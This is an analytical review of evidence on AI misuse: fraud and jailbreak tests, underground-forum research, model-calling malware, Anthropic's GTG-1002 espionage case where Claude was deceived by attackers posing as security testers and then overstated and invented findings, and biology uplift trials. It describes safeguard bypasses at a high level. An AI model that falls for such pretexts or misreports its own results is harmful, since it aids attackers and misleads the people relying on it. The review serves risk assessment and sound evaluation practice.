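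According to the summary, the most useful replies also came almost entirely from models that anyone can download and whose safeguards had been weakened or removed, but the paper's figures suggest a more mixed pattern. Its totals imply 31 model set-ups (some models ran with several reasoning settings), of which only two were uncensored. If all the set-ups received the same requests, those two produced about a quarter of the ready-to-use replies. Mistral Medium, which was not uncensored, had the highest predicted score for information access.

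Innocent excuses raised the actionability score by an average of 0.86 points and the information score by 1.20. They made the most difference for identity theft, where the models nearly always refused openly criminal requests. Adding instructions to ignore safeguards made no measurable difference, though Mai and colleagues expect that more sophisticated instructions would.

The offender's stated level of skill hardly affected the scores either. That describes how the models responded to different requesters, but doesn't show whether a novice could use the replies as well as an expert. The grades are also imperfect. One uncensored model scored 4 for actionability on a request for fake dating backstories, though its reply advised the user to be "authentic and honest." The study covered only text, whereas much reported AI fraud uses synthetic images and video.

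### What criminals say about AI on their forums

Ready-to-use material is of little use to criminals who already have plenty of it. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas, of the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, looked for evidence that AI was changing what ordinary cybercriminals do. They searched a large archive of underground forums and found 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

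Forum users showed a lot of interest in AI but gave few accounts of using it successfully for crime. Sellers advertised "Dark AI," chatbots supposedly built or retrained for criminals. Most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future. People claiming to have developed one widely reported product eventually told the forum that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known trick.

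The people who got the most out of coding assistants could already program and used the assistants mainly for ordinary software tasks. Novices gained little, since they often couldn't tell what was wrong with the code and already had ready-made scripts that worked. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new flaw or meaningfully improve an attack.

Forum members did adopt AI in businesses that already relied on automation and made little money from each victim or customer. They used it to fill websites with text for search engines, run fake social media accounts and hold conversations in romance scams. But some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots, because lonely people were talking to those directly.

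Safeguards seem to have helped, even though people could get round them. From late 2024, forum users found that a trick for bypassing a mainstream model's safeguards usually stopped working within days or a week. They turned to slower and generally worse models that they could run on their own computers. This is compatible with AISI's results, because a small uncensored model may be good enough to write a scam message but not to do a programming job. Hughes and colleagues also suggest measuring how well safeguards work by tracking what sellers charge for forbidden output. In 2023, for example, one seller offered fake nude images of real women for $1 each.

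The team later added data up to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, much as legitimate programmers did. They still used it mostly for generic work, and newcomers still complained that it took expertise to get anything useful. Members often announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it, so writing the software had not been what limited their income.

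Hughes and colleagues describe laboratory demonstrations as a poor guide to what criminals adopt, since experienced researchers with good equipment can do things that forum members can't. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from open forums and that people with a profitable method may keep quiet about it, but they argue that if such methods were widespread, somebody would be selling tools or lessons based on them. That is a good argument against a large hidden change among ordinary cybercriminals, but it hardly applies to spies and closed gangs, who don't need to sell anything.

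The Google Threat Intelligence Group reached a more worrying conclusion from underground forums, reporting that the criminal market for AI tools had matured in 2025 and was making attacks easier for less skilled people. Its published evidence for this is largely sellers' advertisements. Hughes and colleagues also saw such advertisements, but when they looked for satisfied customers, they found hardly any.

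### Malware that calls a model

The same Google analysis, from November 2025, describes five malicious programs with new AI features. Google had seen three of them used in real operations and classed the other two as experimental.

One of the experimental programs, PROMPTFLUX, was supposed to use Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. Its developers had disabled the function that would have installed the new code, and nobody had shown that the program could break into a victim's computer. Google shut down the accounts and other resources behind it. The other experimental program, PROMPTLOCK, was a proof of concept.

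PROMPTSTEAL is much better evidence of real-world use. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used this malware against Ukraine. It prompted a model hosted on Hugging Face to write commands for collecting system information and copying documents, then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

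APT28 evidently thought this worth trying, but it isn't clear what the group gained. The commands were routine, and a programmer could have written them into the malware in advance. Generating them each time might make the malware harder to recognise, but it also makes it depend on an outside service that can cut it off. Of the other two programs seen in operations, QUIETVAULT used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords and similar secrets, and FRUITSHELL carried text meant to confuse AI-based security software.

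A later report from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), found that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Such gains can matter a great deal, though no single one would make a striking demonstration.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which a model did much more of the work. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and identifies it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

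The attackers built software that divided each operation into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote attacks, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People chose the targets and gave approval before Claude launched an attack, used stolen passwords to get further into a target's systems or took data out. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

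Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the attack, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. Its report contains no logs or technical traces that outsiders could use to check the estimate. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers were much more measured about the discovery's significance. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal suggesting that uses of this kind often fail.

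Even if the estimate is right, the share of the work Claude did doesn't measure how useful it was. The people may have done only a tenth of the work, but they decided whom to attack and which results to trust. The results were hard to trust because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. An attacker can test a password in seconds, but needs more knowledge to recognise that a supposed secret is already public.

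The campaign shows that a capable group found the model worth using, most likely because the model let it attack more organisations with fewer people. A handful of successes from 30 targets could be worthwhile for a spy agency if each attempt took only a few minutes of an operator's time. The group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, and Anthropic infers that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign doesn't show that, because the group that ran it was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and had the skill to build the controlling software.

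### Where demonstrations gave warning and where they misled

Tests of AI hacking gave some warning of GTG-1002. Anthropic writes that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It had expected attackers to make more use of them, though the speed surprised it. The disputed 2024 experiment with GPT-4 was also a useful warning, because GTG-1002 relied mostly on existing tools and didn't need a new ability to hack.

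Demonstrations were a worse guide to what novices would do. The testers had correctly shown that chatbots could write malware, but it was wrong to assume that novices had been held back by not being able to write it themselves. Novices on forums could already download malware, and they often couldn't fix the code a chatbot gave them.

The two cases differ mainly in how closely the offender resembled the tester. A state-backed hacking group has programmers, money and time, as a laboratory does, so it can reproduce a demonstration and work around its flaws, which most forum members can't do.

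Two speakers at a London conference gave different accounts of AI and hacking. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, Ben Collier, who co-wrote the forum study, said that most of the coding in cybercrime is the ordinary work of running a small business. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, described a model's takeover of The Last Ones and said, "It was a system that hacked." Both can be right, because Collier was describing what ordinary criminals had done with AI and Beaumont was describing what a leading model could do.

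Real misuse has sometimes shaped the tests. Mai and colleagues cite the GTG-1002 report when explaining why they broke criminal requests into innocent-sounding ones. Other misuses on the forums, such as running banks of mobile phones to keep automated accounts from being blocked, had little to do with the abilities that hacking tests measure.

More recent cases suggest that the gap between skilled and unskilled offenders may be narrowing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company had disrupted since the previous December. CyberScoop reports that they included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing attacks on software flaws. Anthropic claims that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. But the company also cautions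 that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, according to the radio station WDBO.

In a broader analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk offenders now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate AI, and no longer in technical skill. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. That figure covers only offenders Anthropic caught, and it doesn't measure what share of criminals use AI or whether the tools worked. Orchestrating several AI agents is also a skill, which the novices in the forum study mostly seemed to lack.

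### Allowing for misuse that nobody detects

All this evidence comes from misuse that somebody noticed, and the number of unnoticed cases depends on how good detection is. If investigators have the same independent chance of detecting each case, the calculation for a run of failed attempts also gives the largest number of cases that could reasonably have occurred without any being detected. That number is about four if the chance is one in two, and about 300 if it is one in a hundred.

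Nobody knows the real detection rate, and it surely varies. Anthropic can see misuse of Claude but not of other companies' models. GTG-1002 made thousands of requests, at times several a second, which helped expose it. A slower group that made fewer requests might have escaped notice. An offender who asks a commercial model for one convincing email looks much like any other customer.

Detection is probably weakest for models that people download and run on their own computers, since no company sees the requests. These include the uncensored models that gave the most ready-to-use help in AISI's fraud study. A company may therefore find little fraud in its records partly because fraudsters blocked by its safeguards have switched to models that nobody monitors.

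## The biology studies: from a classroom exercise to laboratory trials

Many people fear that chatbots will help someone with no training in biology make a biological weapon. Researchers first tested this in 2023 with a one-hour class exercise. By 2025, researchers were running a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory.

### A one-hour class exercise

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a course session at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Dual-use technology can be used for both good and harm. Three groups of three or four people without advanced scientific training had an hour to see whether GPT-4 and several other chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens, explained in outline how someone might obtain them,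 and pointed to published laboratory instructions. Two groups had to get around occasional refusals, and the third met none.

This was a fairly convincing plausibility demonstration that the chatbots of 2023 would give non-scientists this kind of information. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the exercise didn't test whether the students could have used it. Soice and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert all the way to a pandemic, and that the exercise lacked repeated prompts and detailed records. They nevertheless conclude in their abstract that language models will make such pathogens widely accessible once scientists credibly identify them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

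The exercise also had no group that used only search engines. The students could use search engines alongside the chatbots, so nobody knows how much they would have found in an hour without AI. Soice and colleagues remark that the published instructions are so detailed that a reader has little need of a chatbot to explain them, which would mean that much of the danger was already on the internet.

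The counterargument is that a novice may not know what to search for. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting an assembled answer and hunting for the pieces. That is plausible, but the class exercise couldn't measure the difference.

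Soice and colleagues published the exercise because they wanted policy to change. They called for outside experts to evaluate new models larger than GPT-3 before the public could use them, and for companies to screen all the DNA they make. They also wanted developers to leave the most dangerous papers out of training data, which they thought would exclude less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. Three years later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cited the exercise when describing a belief among researchers and policymakers that language models could help people acquire complex laboratory skills.

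### How a controlled trial measures uplift

A controlled trial gives the same task to two groups, one with AI and the internet and the other with the internet alone. The organisers assign people to the groups at random, because people who chose to use AI might also be more able or determined. The organisers also decide in advance what counts as success, and the graders shouldn't know which group a piece of work came from. If the AI group does better by more than chance would explain, AI is the likely reason.

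The number of participants limits how small an effect a trial can detect. Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet alone and AI raises this to 20%. The trial needs about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If AI raised the rate to 50%, about 20 per group would be enough. A finding of "no significant difference" may therefore only mean that the trial was too small to detect an effect that matters.

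Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a third condition in which the AI does the task by itself. This shows whether people are contributing anything or merely passing on what the model wrote. They measure uplift as a ratio:

> uplift = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. Because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement. They also say researchers who claim to have found no danger should show that the effect is small by testing whether it falls within limits set beforehand.

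The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead. An increase from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 is a fivefold uplift, and so is an increase from 10% to 50%. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that AI has enabled something new. But in a small trial, the comparison group's failure could easily be luck. If each person has a 10% chance of succeeding without AI, there is a 35% chance that all ten members of a comparison group fail.

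### Planning an attack on paper

Two studies in January 2024 compared people planning a biological attack with and without AI. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the one by RAND, an American think tank. Small teams spent up to seven weeks writing attack plans, and each member worked up to 80 hours. According to the abstract, using the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The researchers noted that the results were sensitive to who was in each team, a limitation highlighted in a forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*. With few teams, one knowledgeable member could affect the results more than access to a chatbot could.

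OpenAI instead tested individuals, recruiting 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned the people in each group to use the internet alone or with GPT-4, and gave them tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. On a ten-point scale, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Each comparison had only about 25 people per side, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

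People soon overstated these results. A forum post that reproduced OpenAI's design was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, although OpenAI had reported a possible small effect. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) warned that OpenAI and RAND might both have overstated their own findings. RAND, for example, had studied only whether people could write a plan, but drew a conclusion about the risk of an attack.

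OpenAI gave its participants a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests, whereas RAND's teams used public models, which sometimes refused. RAND's result therefore reflects the safeguards of the time as well as the models' knowledge. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are long out of date.

Anthropic later ran trials of newer models, Claude 3.7 and the Claude 4 family, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the models gave notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies were very small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants, and usually tested one model at a time. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise the developers'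 trials for small samples, missing comparison conditions and inconsistent methods.

A trial that small would be poor evidence for a precise amount of uplift. It can still be a reasonable basis for precautions, because a company that has seen a worrying result needs good evidence to rule the danger out. As in 2024, the trial measured what participants wrote, so a better score didn't mean they could have carried out the work.

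### Novices answering experts' questions

Zhang and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked on problems from eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") biology tasks and had up to 13 hours for the hardest ones. Those with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could compare the models' answers.

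Ten participants with backgrounds outside science and engineering alternated between working with and without AI, so each served as their own comparison. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They did the coding and design tasks, and each worked in only one condition.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold, which is still a large effect, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

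On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts who used the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time.

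AI made no clear difference on one task set, a long virology problem on which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. That fits the idea that much of a chatbot's value to a novice comes from finding the right source. But the team also accidentally left out part of this task's instructions, so the result is less reliable than the others.

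The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25% and a model alone scored 49%. Some participants probably overruled correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring helps on a test that the models mostly answer correctly, but it would be a mistake wherever they are confidently wrong.

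According to the abstract, 89.6% of the participants with AI reported little difficulty obtaining dual-use information. The results section makes only the weaker claim that they gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. Someone who had trouble might not have mentioned it. Many of the questions were also about ordinary science, so there was no reason for a model to refuse them.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

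Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

The participants worked on five tasks, three of which made up the core sequence, which represents the main steps in building a virus from its genetic code. The target was a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The models' misuse filters were turned off. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the criterion.

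| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The last row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered before the trial. Four people succeeded with AI and five without it. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

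The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Reliably detecting that effect would have taken roughly 250 to 300 people per group.

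But a fivefold improvement is unlikely for these models, novices and tasks. The top of the trial's interval, 2.62, is well below that figure, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a safety concern. A doubling remains quite possible, and how worrying that would be depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success could do.

The other results mostly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, the AI group's advantage fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. These leads are not independent evidence, because the steps come in order and a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, but they suggest that AI helped people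 get started.

Because so few people had finished, the team also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence as a whole was 1.32, even though fewer people with AI had completed it, because the model used the results of each task to inform its estimates for the others. This is a sensible way to handle sparse data, but it assumes that AI's effect is related across tasks, and the team chose it after seeing the main result. The estimate suggests at most that AI probably gives a modest benefit. The interval includes 1, so the data don't exclude the possibility that AI made no difference or slightly lowered the chance of success.

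Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong."

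The trial differed from a real attempt in ways that could have made success easier or harder. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real offender would have to obtain. They also tested the steps separately and simplified some of them. But the participants couldn't study the subject outside the sessions and had only eight weeks, whereas a determined offender could take longer. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that the harmless virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, so building it would not prove that someone could make a more dangerous one.

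### Where the novices went wrong

When a novice with a chatbot fails in the laboratory, either the advice was wrong or the novice carried it out badly. These two causes have very different implications for risk, because better models can fix bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to separate them. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, analysed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

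They looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and then assemble them. Choosing is a purely computational problem, so a good model should be able to solve it. Many participants in the AI group had ordered a mix of right and wrong pieces, which made it seem from the trial's records that almost everyone in the group had chosen correctly and then failed in the lab. The notebooks showed which pieces participants used in their last attempt.

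| AI group, DNA task | Original records | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who could have succeeded | 21% | 41% |

About half of the people who attempted the task therefore followed a plan that could not have worked. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the models, which frequently gave incorrect advice. They conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

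Hands-on skill still matters under the reanalysis, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Their 41% success rate may also overestimate how well everyone else would have done with such a plan, because people who spotted the right pieces may have been more careful in the laboratory too. These figures cover only the AI group, so they help explain its failures but don't change the comparison with the internet group.

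By a rough calculation, better advice might have roughly doubled the number of people in the AI group who completed the DNA task. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed it instead of 12, compared with 18% in the internet group. But only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, a task for which the organisers supplied the DNA, so completion of the core sequence could not have risen above 18% unless the models had also helped more with the other tasks.

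### The dispute over hands-on know-how

Sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism often say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that people gain through experience and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can recite a procedure, but a novice still has to carry it out, and someone has to notice when it is going wrong. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. According to the newspaper, nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it.

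In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* with four SecureBio colleagues. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle but object to treating all know-how as one thing. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision or weeks without it, learning to run a procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, including high-schoolers, enter a yearly competition in engineering organisms.

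These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills, but most of those students had teachers. The novices in Active Site's trial did not, so their results are better evidence about someone working alone. Those results partly support each side. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it. But very few novices completed all three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory.

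Researchers disagree mainly about which skills an attack would require. Jia and colleagues claim that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, someone could learn those skills with weeks or months of practice, and a chatbot that shortens the practice is dangerous. The barrier is much higher if even the simplest route can fail in ways that nobody has written down. Researchers can't settle this openly, because describing the simplest route in enough detail to argue about it would help someone follow it.

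Know-how is also only part of what an attacker needs. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's work on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information from a model as one small step in a long process. The attacker must also obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. However, her team found that removing the safeguards from models that anyone can download was cheap and fairly trivial.

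SecureBio's staff contributed to much of this evidence. Two of the class exercise's five authors were affiliated with SecureBio, the organisation developed the Virology Capabilities Test, and its researchers worked on Zhang and colleagues' study, the reanalysis and the essay on tacit knowledge. An organisation that exists to reduce biological risk may be quicker to see it. Active Site's funders include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, although the funders had no authority over the trial's design. Neither connection makes the findings wrong, but the studies are less independent of one another than they appear from their titles.

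### Old models, new models

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By then developers had released newer models, and a null result with the old ones is weak evidence about models that make fewer mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found consequential errors in the transcripts, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of them and handle badly written questions better. The second improvement may matter as much, because novices often don't know how to phrase their questions. People are also getting more practice with chatbots, so a new group of novices might use even the old models better.

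Other tests gave similar results, with limits. The Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test on their own, about as well as teams of top human virologists. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to routine laboratory work in *BenchBench-Protocol*. They collected 149 cases in which scientists had adapted a published procedure for a real experiment, and asked nine models to make the same kind of change. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 59.2% of the available marks, and the others got between 34.1% and 47.1%, so even the best model missed a good deal of what an experienced scientist would have taken into account.

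Better advice doesn't guarantee better results, because a person has to ask for it, recognise it and act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found that models working alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. Participants using the models only had to describe symptoms and read the answer, whereas a novice in a laboratory must also do the work correctly, often over several days.

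The 2026 models' better answers are therefore a reason to expect more uplift than Hong and colleagues found, but they don't measure it, because nobody in the reanalysis tested the improved advice in a laboratory. Once choosing the DNA pieces no longer stops people, another step will, and transcripts from people who never reached that step can't show how hard it is.

To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how uplift rises with scores on standard tests, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction looked worrying. This isn't yet practical for laboratory work, because establishing the relationship would take many trials and Active Site's is the only large one. Test scores may also be a poor guide, since the same generation of models more than tripled novices'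 accuracy on written questions but had no clear effect on their success in the laboratory.

Replaying old transcripts with new models is a cheap way to find out which mistakes have disappeared, and researchers could use the results to decide when another laboratory trial is worth the expense. Active Site says it wants to repeat its trial as models improve, and suggests extending the method to more experienced people, such as doctoral students. They may be the more important group to test, because a trained person can more easily notice when a model's advice is wrong and already has much of the manual skill that the novices lacked.

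## Reporting the result and deciding what to do about it

Some arguments about AI misuse tests could have ended quickly if the testers had published one more fact. For example, outsiders never saw what the 2024 GPT-4 agent had looked up, so they still can't tell whether it worked out its attacks or copied them. Arguments also go unsettled when testers leave out the number of attempts, because nobody can turn "solved at least once" into a success rate without it.

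To judge a plausibility demonstration, a reader needs to know:

1. The exact claim, as the testers worded it before the first attempt, and any later change to it.
2. The model's version, and whether it is the one the public can use.
3. Which safeguards were active, and how hard the testers tried to get round them.
4. The model's tools and all human help, including hints in the prompt.
5. The number of attempts and failures, including those from before the testers settled on a set-up.
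6. The budget for each attempt, in time, tokens and money.
7. The success criterion, who or what applied it, and how the testers checked the successes.
8. A comparison, such as how an older model, ordinary software or a skilled person does on the same task.
9. What the testers withheld for safety, and who else has seen it.

Testers are most likely to leave out the early failures because they think of them as preparation, but an offender would have to do that preparation too.

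### An invented result, written badly and then well

Suppose the testers finally run the simulated break-in, and their company announces:

> In a realistic test, our red team showed that the model can autonomously hack corporate networks and steal sensitive data. We are withholding the details for safety reasons.

The same result, reported properly, might read:

> The March release of the model retrieved a planted string from the records server of a simulated company network in 2 of 20 attempts (10%, exact 95% interval 1% to 32%). We set the criterion and the number of attempts in advance. The model ran as an agent with a command line and free security-testing tools. Its misuse filters were off, and it had no internet access and no human help after the first instruction. Each attempt could take up to 24 hours and $500 of computing, and the average cost was $310. The network had 50 computers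 and standard security software, but no staff monitoring it. Before choosing this set-up, we made 15 attempts with other prompts and tools, and one succeeded. With the filters on, as in the public product, the model failed all 20 attempts, but we did not try to bypass the filters. The previous release, with its filters off, also failed all 20. A professional tester with the same tools retrieved the string in nine hours. We read the transcripts of both successes and found no shortcuts. We are withholding the prompts and the route through the network. A government institute has read every transcript and confirms that nobody helped the agent.

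The first version is technically true except for the word "realistic", which is hard to defend for a network that nobody is watching. But a reader could take it to mean that anyone can reliably use the product on sale to rob any company. The second version rules out that reading and still gives specific grounds for concern. Twenty attempts at $310 each produced two successes, so each success cost $3,100, which many criminal groups could afford.

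The second version also lets readers catch a mistake the company itself might make, which is to treat the 20 failures with the filters on as strong evidence that the filters work. They may well work, but even if they made no difference and the two successes fell at random among the 40 attempts, both would land in the unfiltered half 24% of the time.

Few people will read three paragraphs, so the summary matters most. A good one would be "With its filters off, the model broke into a simulated network with no staff on watch in 2 of 20 attempts," which is shorter than the bad version and much harder to misread.

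### How published standards compare

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer's report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Only information in that report counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores on the benchmark that appear only in someone else's paper.

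The draft guidelines on misuse that NIST published in 2025 are less detailed, but they cover red-teaming directly.

| What to report | STREAM | NIST's misuse draft |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The capability, the feared misuse, and which scores would show or exclude it | The risk and the goal given to the red team |
| Model version | Exact version, and whether it matches the released one | Only as part of a general request for reproducible methods |
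| Safeguards | Which were active, and the effort spent on bypassing them | A list of safeguards and evidence that they work |
| Tools and help | Prompts, tools, agent software, further training | The team's expertise, resources and level of access |
| Attempts and failures | Number of runs, typical and best scores, uncertainty | The team's level of success |
| Budget | Limits on time and tokens | Time and resources available to the team |
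| Success criterion | Scoring rules, graders, checks on the graders | A measure of success, set for the team |
| Comparison | Human scores, or another comparison and a reason for it | Risk relative to tools that offenders already have |
| Withheld details | A statement from an independent party that has seen them | Sensitive details may go only to suitable authorities |

Neither standard quite fits a plausibility demonstration. McCaslin and colleagues wrote theirs for benchmarks and warn that it isn't enough for red-teaming or uplift studies. NIST asks for a high-level summary of how far a red team succeeded but doesn't mention the number of attempts, so a company could follow the draft and report one success without mentioning 500 failures.

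Some of STREAM's extra criteria would improve the list above. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report both the average score and the highest, because one dangerous answer may matter more than a harmless average. They also ask what evidence would disprove the developer's conclusion, whether anyone involved disagreed with it, and how long staff had to think about the results before release. The last question is useful because people in the industry often evaluate models under severe time pressure.

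STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it honestly and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues say nobody should use the score to judge whether a model is safe. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with STREAM, but the reports predate the standard, so they can't show whether developers follow it.

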